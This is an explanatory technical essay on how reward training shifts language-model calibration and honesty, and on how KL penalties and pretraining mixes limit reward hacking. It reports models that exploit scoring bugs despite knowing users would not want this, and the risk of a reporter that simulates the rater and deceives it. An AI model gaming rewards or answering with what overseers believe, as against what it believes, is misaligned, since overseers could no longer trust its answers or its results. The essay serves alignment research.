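# Does keeping a predictive objective during reward training preserve honesty and calibration?

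## The two training objectives, honesty and calibration

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually build one in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict each next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. During post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

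Reward training changes what a model is trained to do. Before it, the model learns to put the right probability on what comes next, including on matters where nobody could be sure, whereas in reward training it learns to get high scores. Researchers have therefore asked whether reward training erodes good qualities that the prediction objective built up, and whether developers can prevent this by keeping that objective active during reward training or by penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier state. The qualities at issue are calibration (confidence that matches accuracy), honesty, and resistance to reward hacking, which is getting high scores by illegitimate means. Discussions often fail to separate these qualities, or the two remedies, but what an experiment can show depends on which quality and which remedy it tests.

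### Predicting text, then earning reward

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a fragment of one. The model gives each token a probability in the light of the tokens before it, and pretraining minimises a quantity that Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

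This is the prediction loss, where $x$ is a passage from the training text $\mathcal{D}$, $x_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers. A token that the model expected with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one expected with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss much more. A model trained only on this loss is called a base model, and it continues documents more readily than it answers questions. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy.

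Post-training normally starts with instruction tuning, which still trains the model to predict text, now using example answers to instructions. Reward training follows. The reward may come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The prediction loss scores every token against text that somebody else wrote, whereas a reward typically scores a whole answer that the model wrote itself.

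Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, combined the two in the objective for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. In slightly simplified notation, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

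Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $x$ is a prompt, and $y$ is the model's answer. The first term is the reward $r(x,y)$, averaged over prompts and answers.

The second term compares the answer's probability under the current model with its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before reward training. If the current model gives an answer probability 0.6 and the reference model gave it 0.2, the ratio is 3, its natural logarithm is about 1.1, and the penalty is about 1.1 times $\beta$. Averaged over the current model's own answers, this log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. The whole term is called the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

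The third term is the negative of the prediction loss on passages $z$ of pretraining text, weighted by $\gamma$. Researchers often label it "ptx", but "pretraining mix" is a plainer name.

Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit over-exploitation of the reward model. They added the pretraining mix because reward training had lowered scores on some standard language tests, a loss they called an "alignment tax". They did not add either term for the sake of honesty or calibration, but the phrase "alignment tax" extends naturally to any good property that a model loses in post-training, including calibration.

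### Why the two restraints differ

The KL penalty and the pretraining mix both limit how much reward training changes the model, but they differ in more than strength because they act on different text. The KL penalty applies only to the model's own answers to the training prompts, while the pretraining mix applies to outside text, where the model isn't answering anyone.

The KL penalty and the pretraining mix also pull the model towards different targets. The KL penalty keeps it close to a reference model, which according to Lambert is most often the instruction-tuned model, as it was for InstructGPT. If instruction tuning has already damaged calibration, the penalty holds the model near that damaged state. The pretraining mix pulls it towards the statistics of the pretraining text, regardless of how instruction tuning changed the model.

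However, the mix does not include the kind of prompts people give the model. Chat models receive their input inside a template whose markers show who is speaking, and a network can learn to behave one way inside the template and another way on a bare web page. A model can therefore have low prediction loss on encyclopaedia articles and still give badly overconfident answers in conversation. The KL penalty does apply to the same prompts as the reward, but a large enough reward will outweigh it.

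The direction of the divergence also matters. The usual KL penalty is reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's own answers. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers, and reward training pushes the split to 99 to 1. Reverse KL is then 0.64, and complete collapse onto one answer would raise it only to 0.69. Forward KL, which averages over the reference model's answers, is 1.61 for the same shift and grows without limit as the abandoned answer's probability approaches zero. Reverse KL heavily penalizes a model for starting to produce answers to which the reference model gave very low probability, but only lightly for becoming too sure of an answer the reference model already gave half the time, which is the fault that matters for calibration.

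Lambert describes a KL penalty on the model's own generated text as the most popular form of restraint as of 2026, and lists the pretraining mix among the other tools that particular teams have used. The mix resembles rehearsal, a method from research on forgetting in which the model keeps training on old text, or on the earlier model's outputs, so that new training does not overwrite what it had learned.

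### Calibration and how to measure it

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the same requirement to image and text classifiers: of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Since no finite test can check every possible level of confidence, researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare, bin by bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the weighted average of the gaps:

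$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

with $n$ answers in all, $|B_m|$ of them in bin $m$, and $M$ bins. Take 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right. They fall into a single bin with accuracy 0.70 and confidence 0.90, and the ECE is 0.20. Now add 100 further answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The ECE halves to 0.10, although the first hundred answers are as overconfident as before.

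Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the mix of questions, so comparisons between models need to use the same test. It also doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that puts 50% on every yes-or-no question and is right half the time has a perfect ECE of 0, even though its answers are no better than guessing.

Researchers must also choose how to measure a language model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability that the model gives to each letter. Open answers are harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to one question, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Both methods measure answer probability, the probability that the model produces a given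 answer. A model can also state its confidence in words ("I'm about 80% sure"), but the stated figure may not match the answer probability.

### Truthfulness, honesty and reward hacking

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the agent believes. Formally, an answer is honest if it is the most probable one under the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent can observe, so a badly informed agent can still be fully honest.

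*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy by comparing a model's belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing its statement with its belief. It defines the belief as the answer the model gives consistently to neutral questions, when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. Some such stand-in for belief is unavoidable. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they could not infer the beliefs of a "big black box" and measured truthfulness instead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise treats honesty as operationally undefined where researchers lack insight into what a model believes to be true.

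Calibration does not guarantee that a model is truthful or honest. A model that answers 1,000 questions at 70% confidence and gets 700 right is calibrated, but if it states every answer without hedging, it also makes 300 false assertions.

People write false things, so a model with exactly the right probabilities for the next sentence of a page on folk remedies will often predict a falsehood. Ren and colleagues recall that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models produce plausible-sounding misinformation, because they repeated popular misconceptions more often. Even larger models later reversed the trend. Since a model may be calibrated about what people write and still be wrong about the world, a claim that it is calibrated should specify which of the two it means.

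Reward hacking includes cases of the other kind, in which a model has the relevant knowledge but acts against it. NIST, the US government's standards institute, uses the term for unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Sometimes the loophole is a bias in the scoring. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models learned to mention them, and their outputs were then used to train further models.

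In other cases the loophole is in the scorer's code. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, describes models that exploited scoring bugs instead of solving the task. METR found that these models disavowed such strategies when asked and showed awareness that users would not want them, so ignorance of the user's wishes does not explain the behaviour.

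Lambert distinguishes these failures from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. A model that over-optimises a reward improves at what the reward measures, even on new examples, but the reward only approximates the intended goal. A model can also hack a reward without being dishonest, as when a coding model hard-codes the expected test results and tells the user so.

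### The hope and the doubt

The hope that a predictive objective will preserve honesty and calibration rests on a property of logarithmic loss. In expectation, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones, a standard result that Guo and colleagues cite. For answers that are right 70% of the time, a model that assigns them 90% probability has an average loss of 0.76 per answer, while one that assigns them 70% has an average loss of 0.61. To predict writing about medicine or chess at low loss, the argument goes, a model needs accurate knowledge of the subject and of how uncertain each matter is. According to this argument, the model cannot lose much of this knowledge while it is still trained on prediction, and it will use the knowledge when it answers, so it will stay truthful and calibrated.

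The last step is the contestable one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, give a reason to believe it and a reason to doubt it. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and is built around a network that predicts what the security camera will show. The developers add a second output, a "reporter", which shares the predictor's inner workings and answers questions in words. The developers train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to know the right answers.

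Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that such a reporter would stay honest on harder questions, because the predictor must already represent the situation and the most natural way to answer may be to translate that representation into language. But another reporter, the "human simulator", would score just as well in training by predicting what a person watching the video would believe and giving that as its answer. The two reporters give different answers when someone tampers with the camera in a way no viewer could detect. The predictor must represent the tampering to forecast the footage, but the human simulator still reports that the diamond is safe.

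Friedl and colleagues formalised the worry in theorems about agents that act optimally under every change of circumstances. If the evaluator makes errors in training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent ends up simulating the evaluator and is dishonest. If the evaluator makes no errors in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. This second theorem shows that such a method can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't give the probability of dishonesty. It also doesn't apply to a method that favours the honest agent, so it doesn't rule out the hope.

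It is doubtful that the prediction loss tilts a model toward being an honest reporter rather than a simulator of the rater. Both can use the same predictor and forecast web pages equally well. Training on human writing also maintains the model's picture of what people believe, which a simulator needs. The argument for a tilt has to rest on the empirical bet that answering from the model's picture of the world is simpler than also using its picture of the rater.

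The measurements so far are mixed. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). However, the models also differed in their post-training, to which the researchers largely attribute the higher honesty scores. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that beliefs read from models' internal activity during strategic games were more accurate than the beliefs the models stated, except in a game with a secret word, where the researchers had to use a less expressive method of reading them.

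*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It inferred each model's underlying belief from many of its responses, then measured how much of that belief's predictive power could be recovered by asking the model once for a probability. The share was over 90% for the best models and considerably lower for weak ones. Because the study relied on the models' responses, it would have missed any belief that didn't affect them.

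## Theory: why prediction training gives calibration and reward training changes it

There are mathematical reasons to expect calibration from prediction training and overconfidence from reward training. One small example illustrates both. Suppose a base model is given many questions that look alike to it. For each, it assigns a probability of 0.70 to answer A and 0.30 to B, the only alternative. The model is calibrated, so A is right on 70% of these questions and B on the other 30%.

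### Log loss as a proper scoring rule

If the model gave A some other probability $p$ on these questions, its average prediction loss would be

$$L(p) = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is zero only at $p=0.7$, and any other value raises the expected loss by the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. A loss is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest at the true probability, and it is strictly proper if it has no other minimum. Squared error is also strictly proper.

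Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the model's score is the probability it puts on the right answer. The expected score is $0.7p+0.3(1-p)$, or $0.3+0.4p$, which rises linearly to its maximum at $p=1$. This is also the expected reward of a model that samples one answer and gets 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Unlike log loss, which penalises certainty that the facts don't support, a plain reward for correctness encourages it.

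Properness alone doesn't guarantee calibration, because it assumes the model is free to output any probability for any case. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with logistic regression, a simple statistical model whose predictions must follow a smooth S-shaped curve. Half the cases belong to class 0, with a measurement spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half to class 1, with the measurement spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The S-curve with the lowest log loss is badly miscalibrated, while always predicting 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

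Błasiok and colleagues therefore look for a weaker condition than achieving the best possible loss. They ask whether anyone could lower a finished model's loss just by relabelling its outputs, for instance by reporting 0.6 wherever it reported 0.7. Under a strictly proper loss, the model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling lowers its loss. The best label for a group of cases is the fraction that come true, so if only 60% of the cases marked 0.7 come true, relabelling them 0.6 lowers the loss. A model can meet this condition while being far from the best predictor. Logistic regression fails the condition because it can't express the relabelling that would lower its loss.

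### Grouping answers by meaning

A language model doesn't output a single confidence value to relabel, so Nakkiran and colleagues group answers by meaning and use the total probability of the most likely group as the model's confidence. They estimate this probability by sampling.

They then define a counterpart to relabelling that adjusts the model's probabilities. On every question where the model has confidence $c$, the adjustment multiplies the probability of each string in the largest class by $e^{\tau}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. This raises the confidence if $\tau$ is positive and lowers it if $\tau$ is negative. The value of $\tau$ can depend on the question only through $c$. The model is locally loss-optimal if no such adjustment lowers its average prediction loss.

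The theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues is that local loss optimality and calibration are equivalent, for any way of grouping the answers. A short calculation shows why. Let $\text{acc}(c)$ be the share of questions at confidence $c$ on which the largest class is right. The adjustment changes the average loss on those questions by

$$\Delta(\tau) = -\tau\,\text{acc}(c) + \log\big(c\,e^{\tau}+1-c\big)$$

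At $\tau=0$ the slope of this expression is $c-\text{acc}(c)$, and the expression curves upwards everywhere. So $\tau=0$ minimizes the loss exactly when confidence equals accuracy. In the paper's example, a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time. Setting $\tau$ to about −0.44 would lower its confidence to 60% and reduce the loss by about 0.023 per question.

### The assumption that pretraining leaves no easy gains

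The equivalence means a real model is calibrated only if pretraining reaches local loss optimality. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it does. They reason that if the model could learn an adjustment that lowers its loss with a little further training, it would already have learned it during pretraining.

This assumption is partly supported. An earlier proof shows that if small networks can carry out a set of adjustments, minimising the loss over slightly larger networks yields a model that none of those adjustments would improve. However, the proof concerns the best network in a family, and gradient descent may find another. The assumption is modest in that it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor. But the adjustment in the illustration reduces the loss by only 0.023 per question, so pretraining would have to achieve quite small improvements.

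Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were poorly calibrated, even though developers had trained them on log loss, which is a proper loss. Błasiok and colleagues attribute this to the difference between training data and new data. The classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so low training loss did not imply low loss on new images. Language models train on so much text, often seeing it only once, that their training loss is close to their loss on new text. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language-model developers monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while classifier developers often kept training after it rose because they cared about the error rate.

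The argument also depends on which adjustments count as easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it must change the probability of the first token, then the second, and so on. To do this correctly, it must estimate at each step how likely the partial answer is to end up in the largest class. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the adjusted token probabilities from those estimates, but they have not proved that a network would learn to do so.

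Their prediction that a base model should be calibrated therefore applies only where the model can tell, before writing anything, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings. A model can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but this is much less plausible for a long calculation, where it typically can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps. The theory thus gives no assurance that even a base model will be calibrated when it reasons step by step, as models now do in much reward training.

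### Why the theorem covers only some training and some text

The theorem connects calibration to prediction loss (cross-entropy), so it can support predictions about pretraining and instruction tuning, which both use this loss. A model that has reached the optimum of some other objective need not be at a low point of the prediction loss, so the theorem's premise may not hold. Nakkiran and colleagues note that calibration after reward training is still possible, but there is no reason to expect it.

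The theorem's calibration guarantee is also limited to the distribution of questions and answers on which the model is locally loss-optimal. Developers don't pretrain models on quiz datasets alone, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the training text is varied enough for a model to behave as though it had trained on ordinary quiz questions. They make an exception for TruthfulQA, whose questions on popular misconceptions are unlike the training text, so miscalibration there would be consistent with the theory.

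To be calibrated on several kinds of text at once, a model must be able to tell them apart. Nakkiran and colleagues show this by enlarging the set of adjustments to include ones that apply to only one kind of text, such as trivia or arithmetic. If the model can recognise arithmetic questions, prediction training can correct its confidence on them separately. But the same ability lets later training change the model's confidence on one kind of text without changing it on the rest.

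Even where the theory applies, it covers only the probability of the model's most likely answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all the other answers would require more adjustments than a network can learn. The theory also does not cover the confidence a model states in words.

### What reward alone favours

With no restraint, training on correctness pushes the model up the line $0.3+0.4p$ until A has all the probability. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the general case, in which maximising expected reward moves all probability onto the output with the highest reward, or onto several outputs if they tie. They point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward and an exhaustive search. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure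 to the expected-reward objective itself, which a KL penalty opposes but does not remove.

Always choosing the most likely answer makes sense for a model that must give a single answer. If the model samples A and B at 0.70 and 0.30, it is right 58% of the time ($0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3$), whereas always answering A is right 70% of the time. Reward training therefore makes the model's answers more truthful, but its probabilities no longer reflect that 30% of its answers are wrong. When the reward is 1 or 0, a wrong guess also scores no lower than admitting ignorance, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) identifies this incentive to guess when uncertain as a key limitation of such rewards. The effect appeared in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), where training on correctness alone raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

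Reward training can concentrate probability on one answer even when others earn the same reward. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied models that learn to find paths through a network, where several paths may be correct. They proved that once a model makes no more errors, further reward training without a KL penalty never makes its choices more even, on average, and tends to make them less even. A small transformer they trained on a 100-node network ended up producing only one path for each pair of endpoints.

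### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty turns the straight line into a curve with its peak below certainty. For a single prompt, which the notation leaves out, training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities summing to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to the probability of one answer, and set the result to zero:

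$$r(y) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, and collecting everything that is the same for all answers into a constant $Z$, gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The best policy under the penalty is the reference model's probability times the exponential of the reward over $\beta$, rescaled to sum to one.

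Let the reference be the model that gives A a probability of 0.70, and let $\beta$ be 0.5. Suppose first that the reward always favours A by 1, perhaps because raters like how it sounds. A's weight is then $0.70\times e^{2}$, or 5.17, and B's is 0.30, so A's probability after rescaling is 0.945.

Suppose instead that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Across these questions, which the model can't tell apart, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The weights are $0.70\times e^{1.4}$ and $0.30\times e^{0.6}$, so A's probability after normalization is 0.839. Even though the reward is always accurate, the model now gives 84% probability to an answer that is right 70% of the time.

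With two answers, the reward affects the optimum only by adding the gap in reward, divided by $\beta$, to the log odds. This is the adjustment in the theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues, with $\tau$ equal to 2 when the reward always favours A and 0.8 when it tracks correctness. The theorem implies that any such change to a calibrated model raises its prediction loss. So training on correctness under a KL penalty, if it reaches its optimum, will make a calibrated model overconfident wherever it gives one answer a higher probability without being certain.

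However, a correctness reward preserves the order of the model's confidence levels. At the same $\beta$, a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.69, 0.8 becomes 0.93 and 0.9 becomes 0.98. More confident answers are still more likely to be right, so a developer could in principle measure the distortion and reverse it. Without the penalty, all three values go to 1 and the original differences can't be recovered. The distortion is also harder to undo when a reward favours answers for reasons unrelated to correctness, because it shifts confidence by different amounts on questions where the model was equally unsure.

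The example assumes that training doesn't teach the model anything new about which answer is right. If accuracy on these questions also rose to 84%, the sharpened model would be calibrated. Sharpening could even improve the calibration of a model that started out underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident on mathematics when the models reasoned step by step.

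### Reading the optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, in which a prior probability times the weight of the evidence, rescaled, gives a posterior probability. Korbak and colleagues take this literally. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Substituting the optimum into the training objective turns it into

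$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained, so maximising reward under a KL penalty is the same as bringing the model as close as possible to the posterior.

The penalty slows training and also gives it a definite target, which is a whole distribution instead of a single best answer. Two answers with equal reward keep the odds they had under the reference model, so if A and B earned equal reward, they would stay at 0.70 and 0.30. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum is unique and gives some probability to every answer the reference model could give.

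Actual training may still miss this optimum. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, training with a KL penalty can also converge to a point where some option has zero probability. The usual penalty is computed on the model's own outputs, so it can't correct the probability of an answer the model never produces.

The Bayesian reading does not make the posterior a well-founded belief about the world. A rise from 0.70 to 0.945 would be correct given evidence 7.4 times as likely when A is right as when B is, but in the example nobody has found such evidence. The factor of 7.4 is $e^{2}$, which comes from the developer's choice of $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 1, the same reward would yield 0.86.

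When the reward is correctness, the update counts the same evidence twice. The model's probability of 0.70 already reflects everything it can tell about these questions, and the average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 contain the same information. Combining them raises the probability to 0.839 without any new information about which answer is right.

Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the reward is still only a proxy, and that the posterior may be a distribution that no network of the given design can represent. They add that the theory is little help in choosing $\beta$, which sets how far confidence moves.

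Their framework separates the choice of target distribution from the method of reaching it, two decisions that reward training usually merges. For example, a developer could aim for the original distribution with offensive outputs removed and the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged. A and B would then keep their odds relative to each other. The overconfidence in the example comes from using correctness to weight answers. A different target, or a reward that is a proper scoring rule for a stated confidence, need not produce it.

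### Forward KL and its limits

Forward KL penalises the model more heavily for abandoning B. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the optimum for both directions. If the reference probability of the favoured answer is $q$ and the reward gap is 1, forward KL puts that answer at

$$\frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta q}}{2}$$

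For other gaps, $\beta$ divided by the gap replaces $\beta$. In the example, forward KL gives A a probability of 0.892 when the reward favours A by 1, and 0.819 when the reward is correctness.

| Training on the example questions | Probability of A | Excess over accuracy | Prediction loss | Sampled answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (calibrated reference) | 0.700 | 0 | 0.61 | 58% |
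| Correctness reward, forward KL | 0.819 | 0.119 | 0.65 | 63% |
| Correctness reward, usual KL penalty | 0.839 | 0.139 | 0.67 | 64% |
| A favoured by 1, forward KL | 0.892 | 0.192 | 0.75 | 66% |
| A favoured by 1, usual KL penalty | 0.945 | 0.245 | 0.91 | 68% |
| Reward alone | 1.000 | 0.300 | no limit | 70% |

Both kinds of KL penalty reduce the overconfidence, but neither removes it at any finite $\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, the optimum moves back towards 0.70 and the benefit of the reward shrinks. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* treats the optimum's distance from 1 as a defect, because it stops the model from always giving the answer that the checker accepts. The paper proposes applying forward KL only among correct answers, which preserves the variety of good solutions. But this lets their total probability rise to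 1, so the penalty no longer limits confidence.

The two directions differ more at small values of $\beta$. With a correctness reward and $\beta$ at 0.05, the usual reverse KL penalty lets the probability of A rise to 0.9999, while forward KL holds it at 0.966. However, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics, and suggests that forward KL kept outputs more varied than was useful.

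Forward KL is better than the usual penalty at keeping a model from growing too sure of a familiar answer, but worse at keeping it from adopting one that the reference model almost never gave. Suppose the reward favours an answer that starts with a probability of 0.001, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta$ at 0.5. The usual penalty keeps that probability at 0.007, but forward KL lets it rise to 0.50. Forward KL penalises only the probability that the old answers lose, and the penalty for halving all their probabilities is fairly small.

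A proof from 2026 shows how far forward KL can be relied on. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study reasoning strategies, which they define as groups of solution attempts that training strengthens or weakens together. They prove that, under either direction of KL, a large enough reward gap relative to $\beta$ drives the optimum as close as one likes to a single strategy. For forward KL, the probability left for everything except the best strategy is at most

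$$\frac{\beta\,\big(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{best})\big)}{\text{gap}}$$

The same algebra applies to answers. In the example with a gap of 1, the bound limits B's probability to at most 0.15, and the actual value is 0.108. As the gap widens, B's probability shrinks in inverse proportion to the gap under forward KL, but exponentially under the usual penalty. For A to reach 0.999, the gap must be about 6 times $\beta$ under the usual penalty and about 300 times $\beta$ under forward KL. With the correctness reward's gap of 0.4, $\beta$ must therefore be below about 0.07 under the usual penalty and about 0.001 under forward KL.

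The proof shows that forward KL is not a guarantee, but it could still be useful at moderate settings. A KL penalty leaves every answer some probability, which is consistent with the proof because that probability can be too small to matter. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues saw accuracy collapse under a KL penalty and a related symmetrical penalty. Those experiments did not include a forward-KL run, so the limit on forward KL rests on the proof.

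### Prediction loss on other text

Up to a constant, forward KL is the prediction loss on answers sampled from the reference model. Because the reference model in the example is calibrated, the correct answers to these questions would contain A and B in the same 70 to 30 proportion, and prediction loss on them would have the same effect. The forward-KL figures therefore also apply to a pretraining mix with weight $\gamma$ equal to $\beta$ in the best case, where the added text consists of the same questions that the reward covers. Even then, a correctness reward raises the probability of A to 0.819.

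An actual pretraining mix consists of text other than the prompts used in reward training. If a network could set its probabilities for each prompt independently, the prediction loss would affect only its behaviour on web pages, and the reward only its behaviour on chat prompts. If the mix were the only restraint, A would then go to 1 on the example questions, however heavily the developer weighted the mix. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for their path-finding models. They show that prediction training reproduces the data's frequencies in contexts that occur in the data, but that any output in other contexts is consistent with the lowest loss.

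Real networks use the same weights for every prompt, so the mix can affect chat prompts through generalisation. A change that made the model overconfident everywhere would raise the loss on web pages, so the mix would counteract it. But a change confined to the chat template would not raise that loss, and raising confidence whenever the template's markers appear is the sort of simple adjustment that Nakkiran and colleagues expect networks to learn easily.

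Theory doesn't settle which of these changes reward training will produce. But it suggests that a developer who wants calibrated answers in conversation should apply the prediction loss to questions and answers in the chat format, where the loss acts directly on the probabilities that reward training affects.

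## Theory: when staying close to the original model prevents reward hacking

The optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. This includes exploits, which are answers that earn a high reward without doing the task. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability, so it gives less protection than developers might expect against exploits that the reference model almost never produces.

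### The price of a rare exploit

Suppose the reference model produces an exploit once in a million answers. If training raises its probability to $p$ and keeps the proportions among all other answers, the KL divergence is

$$p\log\frac{p}{10^{-6}}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-10^{-6}}$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Raising the exploit to 1% costs about 0.08 nats, although the exploit is then ten thousand times as common. Raising it to 50% costs about 6.2 nats.

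If the exploit earns 1 more than every other answer and $\beta$ is 0.02, raising the exploit's probability to 50% adds 0.5 to the reward and only 0.12 to the penalty. The optimal policy raises it further, multiplying the exploit's original odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, so the model produces almost nothing else.

A stronger penalty would contain the exploit. The exploit's probability at the optimum is 99.8% with $\beta$ at 0.05, about 2% with $\beta$ at 0.1, and 0.015% with $\beta$ at 0.2. It is 50% when $\beta$ equals the reward gap divided by $\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is 0.072 here. If the exploit were a million times rarer, with a reference probability of one in a trillion, this threshold would only halve, to 0.036. Forward KL protects less well against rare answers. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the bound of Huang and colleagues implies that all answers other than the exploit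 would have a combined probability of at most 20%.

These figures describe the optimum, and a finite training run may never produce the exploit. A run that samples 100,000 answers has about a 10% chance of producing a one-in-a-million exploit at least once, though a run that samples 5 million almost certainly will. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a common form of reward training that compares several answers to the same prompt. In its equations, a kind of answer that starts with zero probability never appears, and among the kinds that the checker accepts, the one that starts out most common eventually replaces the others. If real training behaves this way, a rare exploit should disappear on problems that the model often solves honestly.

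That reasoning treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts, and one exploit may work on many of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) simulated both situations. When each prompt had its own parameters, the share of hacks stayed below the base model's. When the prompts shared parameters, the share of hacks ranged from 5% to 100% depending on the conditions, and accuracy fell from 93% to zero.

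### Light and heavy tails

A reward usually contains many errors of different sizes, not a single exploit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the answer's true value and $X$ is the error. What matters is how quickly larger errors become rarer among the reference model's answers. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

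$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0$$

Otherwise it is light-tailed. A normal distribution is light-tailed, and a power law is heavy-tailed.

Power-law and exponential errors differ in how far the model must move from the original to gain reward from increasingly extreme errors. In the table, the chance of an error above $x$ is $x^{-3}$ for the power law and $e^{-x}$ for the exponential. In each row, training makes errors above a threshold more common.

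| Distribution of errors | Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Gain in measured reward | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 100 | 1% | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| Power law | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.5 | 0.002 |
| Exponential | 100 | 1% | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Exponential | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0 | 1.00 |

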